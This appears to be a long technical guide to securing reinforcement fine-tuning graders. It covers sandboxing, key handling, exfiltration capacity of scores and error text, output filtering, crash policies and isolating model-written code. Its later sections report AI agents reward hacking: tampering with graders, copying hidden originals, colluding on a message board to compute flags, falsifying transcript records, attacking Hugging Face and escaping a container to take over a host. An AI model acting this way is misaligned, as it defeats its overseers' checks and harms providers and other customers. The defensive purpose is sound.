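METR needs these exceptions because some of its evaluations involve the internet. A Python grader with all its packages already installed usually doesn't need internet access, so a provider should block the network completely. Customers can run graders that need outside services in their own cloud account or on their own server.

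### Packages built into the image

A grader at OpenAI doesn't need to download third-party Python packages from the internet, because the image tagged `2025-05-08` already contains all sixteen permitted packages. The image also contains five sets of language data for NLTK, a text-processing library that normally downloads such data on demand.

A grader can't make up for anything missing from the image. NLTK 3.9.1, the version OpenAI installs, looks for its tokeniser data under the name `punkt_tab`, but OpenAI lists only the older `punkt`. If the list is complete, a grader that calls NLTK's `word_tokenize` function will fail and score every answer 0. Customers can catch problems like this by running the grader on a sample answer before training.

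The packages also get old. By December 2026 the image's date was 19 months in the past, and developers will have fixed many bugs since then. Old security flaws give a hostile customer little extra power, because the customer can already run any code in the sandbox. They matter more when the attack comes from the model's answer. For example, a flaw in the chemistry package RDKit might let a specially written molecule take over a grader that was only supposed to check its structure.

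Updating the packages during a job could make its scores inconsistent. A new version of a text-comparison library may give slightly different scores, so the same answer could earn 0.81 before the update and 0.79 after it. The provider should publish each update as a new image with its own tag and let running jobs finish with the old one. It should also identify images internally by a cryptographic hash, because somebody could otherwise attach an existing tag to different contents. The host's software and the sandbox are separate from the image, so the provider can update them at any time.

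OpenAI's image tag would allow such updates, but its documentation lists packages only for the May 2025 image. Now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, it has little reason to publish another image. Microsoft's published grader format has no field for an image version, so customers apparently can't choose when to move to newer packages. If Microsoft keeps the same package versions, its established customers could still be using them in April 2027, almost two years after the date on OpenAI's image.

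### Customers' own images and keys at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI gave customers much more freedom in its managed service, which has since stopped taking new jobs. Its *Developing Evaluators* describes how the company's software installed any packages listed in the customer's project. Customers could also supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a disk image. The company's *Remote Agent Quickstart* gives an example that installs the Chromium web browser for a job in which the model learns to draw.

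Fireworks put some restrictions on these files:

- The image had to start from a version of Debian Linux or a close relative such as Ubuntu.
- The Dockerfile could have only one build stage.
- Fireworks ignored instructions that declare network ports or storage volumes.

These restrictions suggest that Fireworks translated the Dockerfile into its own image format instead of passing it to Docker unchanged. Fireworks says only that evaluators ran in "sandboxed environments".

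If a provider accepts Dockerfiles, customers' code also runs while the provider builds the image, because the `RUN` instruction can execute any command. The commands in the example download software from the internet. The provider therefore has to isolate its build machines as strictly as the graders, which Hugging Face had not done.

#### Network access during scoring

Fireworks evaluators, too, very probably had internet access while they scored answers. The quickstart prompts the customer for an OpenAI API key and uploads it to Fireworks for the evaluator, which could use the key only by connecting to OpenAI. Fireworks also recommended grouping API calls to "reduce network overhead". It did not publish whether evaluators could reach the whole internet or only certain hosts.

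#### How the evaluator got its keys

The upload command read the customer's keys from a file named `.env` and stored them with Fireworks as secrets. Fireworks AI's *Using Secrets* explains that the service then passed them to the evaluator as environment variables, named values a program receives when it starts. This keeps keys out of the source code. In its later deprecation notice, Fireworks warned customers never to put keys in code, datasets or run reports.

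However, every package in the evaluator can read the environment variables. By default, so can any program that the evaluator starts, including code the model wrote. With internet access, such code could send the keys to an attacker. Fireworks said it would inject "all secrets" created on the customer's secrets page, which suggests that an evaluator received keys it didn't need.

The keys may also have ended up in the image. In the quickstart, the customer saves `.env` in the evaluator's directory, and the sample Dockerfile's `COPY . .` instruction copies everything in the build directory. Unless something excluded `.env`, the image would have contained the keys in plain text. Fireworks doesn't say whether its software excluded the file. Customers can keep it out of the image by listing it in `.dockerignore`.

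METR's proxy makes keys safer to use by keeping them outside the sandbox. The sandbox sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds it if the request matches a rule for that host and path. Code in the sandbox can then use the service without reading the key. However, METR notes that some web pages repeat a request's headers in their reply, which would reveal the key, so the rule should name only the paths the grader needs. The key should also have a spending limit, because hostile code could still make expensive requests through the proxy.

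### Files left over from earlier calls

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says whether a grader's files remain from one call to the next. If a sandbox serves several customers, leftover files could expose one customer's answers to another. A hostile customer could also change the installed software, for example by editing the text-comparison library so that it returns wrong scores for the next customer.

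The provider prevents this tampering by making the image read-only inside the sandbox, and adds an empty temporary disk for the grader's own files. Deleting that disk doesn't clear data left in memory, which is one more reason to start a new sandbox for each customer.

Leftover files can distort training even within one customer's job. Suppose a grader saves the program from each answer as `/tmp/solution.py` and tests that file. If an answer contains no program, the grader saves nothing but still runs the test, so in a reused sandbox it tests the previous answer's program.

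In the earlier example, four answers score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the third answer contains no program and inherits the first answer's score, the scores become 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.625. The update then weights the third answer by +0.375 instead of −0.375, so training sometimes rewards the model for writing no program.

PrairieLearn avoids this by starting a container for each grading job and copying in the files it needs. It warns that large files slow this down and recommends building them into the image if many questions use them.

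Other services may reuse more between calls. Fireworks may have reused evaluators, since it advised customers to store the results of computationally intensive calculations, which would help with later answers only if those results survived between calls. But the advice could also refer to repeated work within a single call. Amazon's Lambda often keeps a function's environment for later calls, including files in `/tmp`, so customers who grade there should delete their files.

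A customer can look for leftover files with a short grader:

```python
import os

def grade(sample, item):
    found = os.path.exists("/tmp/marker")
    open("/tmp/marker", "w").close()
    return 1.0 if found else 0.0
```

If any call returns 1.0, files survive between calls. If every call returns 0.0, the provider may delete the files, or it may have sent each call to a different sandbox. Customers therefore shouldn't rely on a clean disk. They can protect a grader from leftover files by having it create a new directory with a random name for each answer and read only from there.

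## Controlling the scores, errors and logs that leave the sandbox

A Python grader with no network access still sends data out of its sandbox, because the training job needs a score and the customer needs to know what went wrong when the grader fails. A hostile grader can hide other information in those outputs. The risk depends on how much information each output can carry and whether the sandbox contains anything worth stealing.

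### What a grader sends back

Between them, OpenAI and Microsoft document six kinds of output, all of which reach the customer in some form:

| Output | When the customer sees it | What the grader controls |
|---|---|---|
| Score | As an average in the metrics of each step | One number per answer |
| Error counts | In the metrics of each step | Whether a call fails |
| Running time | As an average in the metrics of each step | How long a call takes |
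| Tracebacks | As a sample, if too many errors make the job fail | Free text |
| Validation results | After each validation step | One number per answer |
| Response to a test call | Immediately | A number, a running time and possibly free text |

A traceback, Python's report of a crash, lists the lines of code that led to the error and ends with a message. The grader's author can put any text in that message with `raise ValueError(text)`.

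A hostile grader can send data out of the sandbox even through an error count. In the step from OpenAI's metrics record, it could have crashed on anywhere from 0 to all 501 answers, so the count could have encoded about nine bits.

The validation results are more detailed than the averages. OpenAI combined the prompts, answers and grader outputs from each validation step into a run in its evals product, where customers could inspect individual answers. OpenAI had made that product read-only by mid-November 2026 and scheduled it to shut down on 30 November. Microsoft also creates an evaluation for each RFT job and shows the scores of every run.

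Some services accept more than a score from a grader. In Fireworks AI's managed service, which the company has since removed, an evaluator's result also had fields for a reason, metrics, intermediate outputs and an error. Extra fields help customers debug their graders, but each one that holds text gives hostile code more room to send data out of the sandbox.

### Running a grader outside a training job

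Both companies have offered an interface for testing a grader before training. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, August 2025) announced Microsoft's version as a way to catch a faulty configuration early and see what scores a grader gives. According to Microsoft's *Run a grader*, the customer submits a grader, which can be a Python program, along with a made-up answer and, optionally, a dataset row.

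Customers can repeat such test calls as often as the provider allows. OpenAI's automatic screening of training files begins when a job starts, so it apparently doesn't cover the rows in test calls.

Microsoft and OpenAI list the same fields in the response, including the score, the running time, eleven yes-or-no error flags and three text fields. One of the text fields, `python_grader_runtime_error_details`, describes a crash in the customer's code. Neither company gives a maximum length for the text or says whether it includes the grader's own error message.

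Neither says whether test calls use the same sandbox as training. The test response and the training metrics use the same names for Python errors, which suggests that they share some software, but not necessarily the same sandbox. A provider should use the same sandbox for both, because an attacker would otherwise pick the weaker one.

### How much data the scores can carry

Suppose a grader could somehow read a 40 GB file of model weights, which is the size of a model with 20 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. OpenAI's metrics record implies 20 validation answers per step. If each score is a 64-bit number, one validation step can carry

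20 × 64 bits = 1,280 bits = 160 bytes

and the whole file would need 250 million validation steps. At the 732 seconds per step in the record and OpenAI's price of $100 per hour, that would take about 5,800 years and cost $5 billion.

This upper bound is for one grader and 20 answers, and it assumes that the customer sees every score at full precision and that the grader can use every possible 64-bit value. A customer who sees only the average gets at most 8 bytes per step, though OpenAI reports a separate average for each part of a combined grader. OpenAI also accepts up to 1,000 validation examples, which would raise the upper bound to 8,000 bytes per step. Even with 1,000 examples, the file would need five million steps.

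Credentials, however, are small enough to leak this way. The two-kilobyte key from the earlier example would fit in the output of 13 validation steps, or of a single step with 1,000 examples.

Error text can carry far more than scores. Suppose the provider returned up to 1 MB of it from each test call. Encoding arbitrary data as text adds about a third to its length, so each call could carry 750 kB:

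| Route | Capacity | Two-kilobyte key | 40 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, 20 validation answers | 160 bytes per step | 13 steps | 250 million steps |
| Scores, 1,000 validation answers | 8,000 bytes per step | 1 step | 5 million steps |
| Score from a test call | 8 bytes per call | 250 calls | 5 billion calls |
| 1 MB of error text from a test call | 750 kB per call | 1 call | About 53,000 calls |

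At ten calls per second, the last route would take an hour and a half. The 1 MB is an assumption, but a provider that sets no limit on error text could allow more. Logs could carry just as much data if the provider showed customers everything a grader prints.

### Reading a secret out of the trained model

A hostile grader can also leak data through the model it trains. The customer writes prompts such as "What is bit 17?", and the grader checks the model's answers against a secret it has found in the sandbox, returning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model guesses at random at first, but training makes the correct answers more likely. After the job, the customer recovers the secret by asking the trained model the same questions.

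This is slow. With OpenAI's maximum of 50,000 training rows and one bit per row, a model that memorised everything would hold 6,250 bytes, about three of the two-kilobyte keys. At that rate, the 40 GB file would take 6.4 million jobs. In practice a model would probably learn much less, since it would have to memorise thousands of unrelated bits from right-or-wrong scores alone.

But the provider can't close this route by hiding scores or deleting logs, because training only works if scores change the weights. OpenAI checks each finished model for 13 categories of harmful content, such as harassment and illicit advice, and blocks models that fail, but a model that recites ones and zeros would presumably pass.

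The best protection is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. It normally holds the customer's code, a row of the customer's data and an answer from the model the customer is paying to train. The provider loses nothing if these leak to the customer. Scores, errors and logs become dangerous when the sandbox also contains a cloud credential, another customer's leftover files or the model's hidden reasoning.

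Scores, errors and logs are of little use to an attacker who has tampered with a package. The package may run in many customers' graders, but its outputs go to those customers, not to the attacker.

### Checking each reply

Filtering the outputs is still worthwhile as a second layer of defence, and it also protects training from ordinary bugs. The natural place to filter them is the broker from the reference design, which passes messages between the training system and the sandbox.

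#### Accept only a finite number

Floating-point numbers include infinity and a special value called NaN, "not a number", which results from calculations such as infinity minus infinity. If one of four scores is NaN, so is their average. Under the textbook rule all four factors then become NaN, and the update can ruin the weights. Python's standard JSON reader accepts `NaN` by default, so the broker has to check for it:

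```python
import json, math

def read_score(reply, low=0.0, high=1.0):
    if len(reply) > 64:
        raise ValueError("reply too long")
    value = json.loads(reply)
    if type(value) not in (int, float) or not math.isfinite(value):
        raise ValueError("not a finite number")
    return round(min(max(value, low), high), 3)
```

The function checks the length before it reads the reply, so hostile code can't make the broker parse a huge document. It also rejects text, lists and the values `true` and `false`, which Python would otherwise treat as 1 and 0.

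#### Clip and round it

A faulty score can harm training even when it is finite. Suppose four answers should score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, but a bug gives the last one 1,000. The average becomes 250.375. If the update weights each answer by its score minus the average, the best answer gets a weight of about -249, and the model is trained away from it. Clipping the faulty score to 1 lowers the average to 0.625 and gives the best answer a weight of +0.375. The faulty answer gets the same weight, so clipping limits the damage, but the update still reinforces an answer that should have scored 0.

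Google clips rewards to between −1 and 1. OpenAI clips the output of model graders to a range the customer can set (0 to 1 by default), but doesn't say that it clips Python graders. The sample endpoint grader in Microsoft's preview has a pass mark of 8, so scores there can apparently exceed 1. A provider could let customers choose the range for each job, as long as the broker enforces it.

Rounding to three decimals leaves 1,001 possible scores between 0 and 1. That is enough for the smooth scores OpenAI recommends, but it cuts the data each score can carry from 64 bits to about 10. Twenty validation scores could then carry 25 bytes instead of 160, and sending out the two-kilobyte key would take about 80 validation steps instead of 13.

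#### Cap and redact error text

To fix most bugs in their graders, customers need only the type of error, the line number and a short message. The broker could pass on the names of Python's built-in errors, replace all other names with "custom error", and cut the message to 200 characters. Each test call could then carry about 150 bytes out of the sandbox, so extracting the 40 GB file would take about 270 million calls.

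Redaction removes sensitive text, such as anything that looks like a key or an internal file path. It catches accidental leaks but won't stop an attacker, who can encode a key so that no filter detects it. The length limit still restricts how much text an attacker can get out, however it is encoded.

Error messages often quote the input that caused them. If a grader tries to convert the answer "Paris" into a number, Python's message includes the word `'Paris'`. With a medical dataset, the message could include part of a patient's record, so the provider should restrict its staff's access to error logs as strictly as their access to the data. Pages that display the messages must also treat them as plain text. Otherwise a grader, or an answer quoted in an error, could insert a script that runs in a support engineer's browser.

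#### Limit the call rate

The provider should limit test calls per customer, not just per API key, because a customer can create many keys. At one call per second and 150 bytes per call, copying the 40 GB file out of the sandbox would take more than eight years. A two-kilobyte credential would take only 14 seconds, so a rate limit can't make it safe to leave credentials in the sandbox.

#### Keep audit records

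For each call, the broker should record the customer, the time, a hash of the grader's source, the running time, the score before and after clipping, and the type of error. The grader must not be able to change these records. The broker doesn't need to record the answer or the dataset row, and doing so would turn the log into another store of confidential data.

With these records, the provider can spot a customer who makes thousands of test calls that all crash, or a grader whose scores look like random digits. If somebody later finds a flaw in the sandbox, the records also show whose code ran there.

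### How failures change what the model learns

A grader that crashes or never replies leaves the training job without a score. OpenAI scores the answer 0, whereas Microsoft's endpoint grader retries the call and then discards the rollout. OpenAI doesn't publish how many errors make a whole job fail.

The two policies teach the model different things. Suppose four answers deserve 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the grader crashes on the best one. The table shows the factor with which the textbook rule pushes each answer:

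| Answer | Correct score | No crash | Crash scored as 0 | Rollout discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.625 | −0.125 | No push |
| Second | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.333 |
| Third | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.167 |

When the grader crashes on the best answer, scoring the crash as 0 trains the model to give that answer less often, as if it were worthless. Discarding the answer avoids this, but the model learns nothing from it. Both approaches reinforce the second-best answer more than it deserves.

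#### When a zero is the right score

If the model's answer caused the grader to crash, discarding the answer would be worse than giving it a score of 0. A score of 0 teaches the model to stop writing text that the grader can't parse. If the provider discards such answers, the model gets a penalty only for wrong answers that the grader can read, so training could shift it towards unreadable ones.

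The provider has to find out what caused each failure. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on training a coding model, describes how the model's developers first scored failures of the testing system as 0. This penalised every task that depended on the broken component and made the fault look like a weakness of the model. They then drew up a fixed list of system failures. When a failure is on the list, the training system retries. If the retry fails, it marks the answer with a value outside the normal score range and leaves it out of both the average score and the training update. It attributes all other failures to the answer.

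A fixed list also guards against answers that break the sandbox. In an earlier example, a mathematics grader evaluated `10**10**10` until it ran out of memory. From outside, the lost connection could look like a network fault, so a careless provider would discard the rollout. The broker should attribute timeouts and exceeded memory limits to the answer unless the host was clearly overloaded.

Other teams that train models in sandboxes have made similar choices:

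| Work | Failure | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Master* (2026) | A container doesn't start | Leaves the affected tasks out of scoring and the update |
| *ClawGym II* (2026) | The sandbox doesn't start or returns an HTTP error | Discards the rollout and leaves it out of the average and the update |
| *Code-A1* (2026) | The sandbox server doesn't respond | Tries up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts, then scores 0 |

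*Code-A1* defends the zero score by arguing that all answers in a group get the same score, so every factor is zero. That holds if the sandbox fails for the whole group, but the earlier table shows the result when it fails for one answer out of four.

Discarding answers also stops working when only one answer to a prompt is left, because its score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A provider that sees this often should pause the job and fix the sandbox.

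#### How much failure training can tolerate

Sandbox failures can be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found at least one failure caused by the sandbox in about 16% of a sample of early rollouts. Container images had nearly filled the hosts' disks, and the constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes until they timed out. Such timeouts alone spoiled 6–7% of all rollouts. The team had been adjusting its training settings without success, because the fault was in the sandboxes. Its coding agents used the sandbox for many steps, so a grader that runs once per answer should fail less often.

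*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, gives a formula for the effect when every score is either 0 or 1. Let ρ⁻ be the share of correct answers that wrongly get a 0, and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that get a 1. The average learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If random crashes turn 7% of correct answers into zeros and the grader makes no other mistakes, J is 0.93. Training then loses 7% of its signal but still moves in the right direction on average.

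*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests that models can tolerate much more scoring error. The researchers trained models on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted scores. When 5% of wrong programs passed, the best average test score was 0.892 with 5% of correct programs failing and 0.896 with 50% failing. It fell to 0.781 only when both error rates reached 50%, where a score gives no information about whether the program is correct. All runs used the same random seed, so the small differences mean little.

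In practice, grader failures are rarely random. If a grader times out mainly on long programs, training will teach the model to write short ones, even where the task needs a long one. An overall failure rate of 2% can hide a rate of 50% on one kind of task. Providers should report failures by task as well as in total.

#### What customers can do

In OpenAI's Python interface, a grader can't report that it was unable to score an answer. It can only return a number or crash, and a crash also counts as a score. Fireworks AI's result object had a separate field, `is_score_valid`, that could have been used to report this.

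Microsoft advises customers to handle every error inside the grader and always return a number, because too many exceptions make the job fail. Following this advice literally can hide bugs. For example, the dataset might call a field `reference_answer` while the grader looks for `answer`. If the grader catches all errors and returns 0, every answer scores 0, the error count stays at zero and the job runs to the end without teaching the model anything.

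A better rule is to catch only the errors that a bad answer can cause, such as text where a number is required, and return a low score for those. Other errors should crash the grader, so that they appear in the metrics and stop a job that would otherwise waste the customer's money.

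## Grading answers that contain code or attack the grader

A grader for programming tasks usually has to run the model's answer to find out whether it works. The model's code then runs in the same sandbox as the customer's tests and scoring code. Even if the sandbox fully protects the provider, the score can still be wrong, because nothing inside the sandbox separates the answer from the code that scores it.

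Training can make a rare exploit common. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so four honest answers would all score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. If one of the four instead tampers with the grader and scores 1, the average is 0.25. The textbook rule then makes that answer more likely, with a factor of 0.75, and each honest one less likely, with a factor of 0.25, so the model learns only to cheat from that prompt. A small job grades about 10,000 training answers. If one in a thousand tampers successfully, the job will reward cheating about ten times, even if training doesn't make cheating more common.

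### Weak tests, tampering and escape attempts

A weak test gives points to a program that doesn't do the task. *Training Large Language Models with Interpreter Feedback using WebAssembly* prints an example from AceCode-87K, a public set of programming problems. The model has to write a function, `find_palindromes`, that takes a list of strings and returns only the palindromes. A function that returns its input unchanged passes six of the problem's 17 tests, because the lists in those six contain only palindromes. Three of the six are the same test, a list containing one empty string.

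If the score is the share of tests passed, this useless function gets 0.35. The article's own reward, 2 × (share passed)³, is much stricter and gives it 0.09 out of a possible 2. But if the model's other attempts score even lower, the update still favours the useless function. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the program did nothing forbidden.

Tampering means the program changes how it is scored. It might edit the tests, read the expected results or replace a function that the grader relies on. OpenAI found a case in its own training runs. An agent had to recreate a software package and could compare its version's behaviour with the hidden original through a testing interface. It found a flaw in the interface that let it access the original. The agent noted a possible "grading integrity issue" in its reasoning, then copied the original into its submission. The submission earned a high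 reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

In an escape attempt, the program tries to reach something outside the sandbox, and doing so may not affect its score. Escape attempts can be hard to distinguish from tampering, because an agent may attack its surroundings just to finish the task. In another of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a local social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. According to OpenAI, the agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time from there, which also earned it a positive reward.

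| | Weak test | Tampering | Escape attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program does | Passes without doing the task | Changes or reads something the scoring depends on | Tries to reach other systems |
| Who is harmed first | The customer, whose model learns the wrong thing | The customer, whose model learns to cheat | The provider and its other customers |
| Main remedy | Better tests | Keep the tests and the scoring out of the program's reach | A strong sandbox with no network access |

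Weak tests are the easiest to find before training. The customer can run the grader on a few deliberately useless answers, such as a function that returns nothing or returns its input. Any test that one of these answers passes needs a harder test alongside it.

### Parsing an answer instead of running it

A grader that never runs the answer avoids most of the danger, and many answers can be graded this way. If the task asks for a result instead of a program, the model can return JSON, and the package jsonschema can check its structure. Python's `ast.literal_eval` reads a list or a number without running any code. When the answer is a program, ast-grep can check whether it calls a certain function, but not whether it works. OpenAI's grader image includes both jsonschema and ast-grep.

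Some parsers can execute code contained in the text they parse. SymPy, a package for symbolic mathematics, has a `sympify` function that turns text into a formula by passing it to Python's `eval`. A customer who only meant to compare two formulas could therefore run a program contained in an answer. PyYAML can also create arbitrary Python objects if the grader uses its unsafe loader instead of `safe_load`. OpenAI's image includes both packages. Before parsing a formula, a grader should reject any answer that is too long or contains names or characters that don't belong in a formula.

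### A unit-test grader before and after the split

When the grader has to run the answer, it should give the answer's code as little as possible. Suppose the customer has stored each test for `find_palindromes` as an input and an expected result. The simplest grader runs everything in one process:

```python
def grade(sample, item):
    env = {}
    exec(sample["output_text"], env)
    passed = 0
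    for test in item["tests"]:
        result = env["find_palindromes"](test["input"])
        if result == test["expected"]:
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(item["tests"])
```

The answer's code shares memory with the grader here, so it could find the expected results in `item` or change functions that the grader uses later. It could also return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, which would make every comparison succeed. The WebAssembly tool's sandbox protects the training machine, but it leaves the score open to similar tampering because the model's code runs alongside the assertions that test it.

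The second version runs the answer in a new process for every input:

```python
import json, subprocess, sys, tempfile

RUNNER = """
import json, sys
job = json.load(sys.stdin)
env = {}
exec(job["code"], env)
print(json.dumps(env["find_palindromes"](job["input"])))
"""

def run(code, value):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
        process = subprocess.run(
            [sys.executable, "-I", "-c", RUNNER],
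            input=json.dumps({"code": code, "input": value}),
            capture_output=True, text=True,
            timeout=5, cwd=folder, env={})
    return json.loads(process.stdout)

def grade(sample, item):
    passed = 0
    for test in item["tests"]:
        try:
            result = run(sample["output_text"], test["input"])
        except (ValueError, RecursionError, subprocess.TimeoutExpired):
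            continue
        if result == test["expected"]:
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(item["tests"])
```

The new process receives the program and one input, and sends back text. The grader converts the text into plain data and compares it with the expected result, which it never sent to the process. A program that prints an invented result still fails unless that result is correct. The special object no longer works, because only text passes between the processes. If all 17 tests reach the five-second limit, grading takes about 85 seconds, which is within OpenAI's two-minute limit.

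The split can cause problems for honest answers. A correct program that also prints a debugging message will fail, because its output is no longer valid JSON. The customer can warn the model about this in the prompt or have the grader read only the last line. Functions that return something other than plain data also need a conversion step.

A separate process is also a weak boundary by itself. Both processes normally run as the same user, so the answer's code may be able to read the grader's files or memory, depending on the provider's configuration. Python's time limit stops only the process the grader started, so a background process can survive into the next test. Endless output could fill the memory before the five seconds are up. Running the answer as a different user with fewer rights solves some of these problems, and running it in a second sandbox solves most of them.

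| What the answer's code could do | One process | Separate process, same user | Second sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the expected results | Yes | Possibly, through shared files or memory | Only by escaping |
| Change the comparison or the score | Yes | Possibly, by attacking the grader's process or files | Only by escaping |
| Affect a later test of the same answer | Yes | Yes, with a background process or leftover file | Not if each test gets a new sandbox |
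| Use up the grader's memory | Yes | Yes, unless it has its own limit | No |

If the score depends on speed, the grader should also measure the time from outside the program's process, because the program can change the clock functions inside it.

#### Why an exit code is not enough

Many graders check only a program's exit code, a number it returns when it stops, which is normally zero for success. *RL training*, a guide to the cloud company CoreWeave's sandboxes, includes an example. The reward function runs each answer in a separate sandbox and rightly calculates the score outside it. But it gives 1.0 to any program that exits with zero, so a program that only prints one word gets full marks. CoreWeave uses this function on toy problems. Adding tests to the same program would not be enough, because the answer's code could exit with zero before the tests ran.

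Agents that edit files are harder to grade safely. In CoreWeave's version for agents, the model works in a sandbox for up to ten steps by default. The training program then runs the task's test command in the same sandbox and awards 1.0 if the exit code is zero. Although the program calculates the reward outside the sandbox, the model could have influenced the exit code by editing the tests or the program that runs them. A safer grader copies only the files that the task asked for into a new sandbox, adds the original tests and runs them there.

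### When a customer needs an endpoint

The split grader may work at OpenAI, whose documentation allows "arbitrary python code" and neither permits nor forbids starting another process. A customer who still has access can find out with a test call. Even if it works, the published limits on memory, disk and time presumably cover the grader and the model's program together. OpenAI also doesn't document a way to request a second sandbox or run a program under a different user.

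The customer therefore needs to run the grader elsewhere in several cases:

- The model's code needs a sandbox of its own, for instance because the model is skilled at finding security flaws.
- The task uses a language such as Go or Java. OpenAI lists only Python packages, so customers can't count on finding a compiler in the image.
- The tests need a database, a browser or a large code repository.
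- An agent has changed files, and the grader has to inspect them.

Invited Microsoft customers can use an endpoint grader for answers that contain code, and Amazon's and Google's customers can use a function in their own cloud account. The customer's server still has to pass the model's code to a separate sandbox, because moving the grader doesn't isolate it from that code.

Providers could make this unnecessary by offering graders a second sandbox as a built-in function. The broker from the reference design would pass the program and one input to that sandbox and return the output text. None of the providers documents such a function for its Python graders.

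### Comparing scores with an independent check

No split can fix a weak test, and a customer may not notice the weakness until the model has exploited it. OpenAI recommends comparing a model grader's scores with evaluations by human experts. A model that has learned to exploit the grader will get high scores from it but poor evaluations from the experts. The same comparison works for graders written in Python.

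The validation scores in an RFT job can't replace this check, because they come from the same grader. If the model learns to exploit that grader, its validation scores rise too, and OpenAI would keep the checkpoints that exploit it best.

Customers can keep some tests out of training. If the pass rate on the training tests rises from 40% to 90% while the pass rate on the held-back tests rises only from 40% to 45%, the model has probably learned something about the training tests instead of the task. For many programming problems, the customer can also generate new random inputs and compare the answer's results with those of a correct program kept outside the sandbox.

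People should also read some of the highest-scoring answers. If 5% of them involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 50 chosen at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one case. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 40%, so a clean sample doesn't rule out a rare trick. When the US standards agency NIST searched old evaluation records for cheating, an automated tool flagged suspicious records and people confirmed each reported case. NIST warned that the tool could still have missed some. CAISI, the agency's centre for testing AI, advises evaluators to search for cheating proactively.

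Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A model grader also needs an independent check because an answer can contain text meant to persuade it. OpenAI lists this among the known forms of reward hacking. In the earlier security policy example, a combined grader gave equal weight to a correct verdict and a model's rating of the explanation, so an answer with the wrong verdict still earns 0.5 if its explanation persuades the model to give a perfect rating. If the customer multiplies the two scores, that answer earns 0, while a correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.75 earns 0.75.

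### How OpenAI's agents attacked an evaluation

The most detailed evidence about attacks on graders comes from OpenAI's internal training and evaluation systems in 2026, not from customers' fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a string, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Because of this volume, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

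About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a shared message board. Within hours, some had worked out how the evaluation calculated its flags and could produce the flag for any task without doing the task. One agent retrieved a real flag and confirmed that it matched the one calculated with the default seed, the starting value of the calculation.

A grader that checks for a secret string, or flag, should generate it at random for every run and keep it from the agent until the agent has done the task. If the agent can calculate the flag, producing it doesn't show that the agent did the task.

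According to METR, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the calculated flags. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check of whether the agent used the intended security flaw. They didn't know that OpenAI had left that check out. So they kept working on ways to fool it, in three main directions:

- **Replacing the target.** The agents tried to swap the program they had to break into for an easier one. One evaluation run got OpenAI's internal package server to store an image controlled by the agents under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. A grader that selects images by cryptographic hash would have rejected the substitute.
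- **Tampering with the record.** METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, because the command shown was not the one that had run. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, so the two reports may be describing different records.
- **Tampering with the grading.** Some agents tried to inject code into the evaluator's container or to print output that would mislead it.

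About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions online. OpenAI also reports that some agents continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag, which partly supports METR's conclusion. Either way, a provider has to protect the grader's source code as well as the reference answers.

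Impossible tasks played a large part. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Customers can avoid impossible tasks by running a known correct solution to each task through the grader before training and removing any task whose solution fails.

On 19 July, some of the agents also attacked the sandbox, using a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the host machine.

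### How often released models cheat

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table includes further results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

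| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures don't predict how often a model would attack a grader during RFT. Gray Swan's count of cheating includes tampering with a scorer but also other misconduct. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test also measures finished models, whereas an RFT job keeps changing the model and may reward the behaviour that the model's developer trained away.

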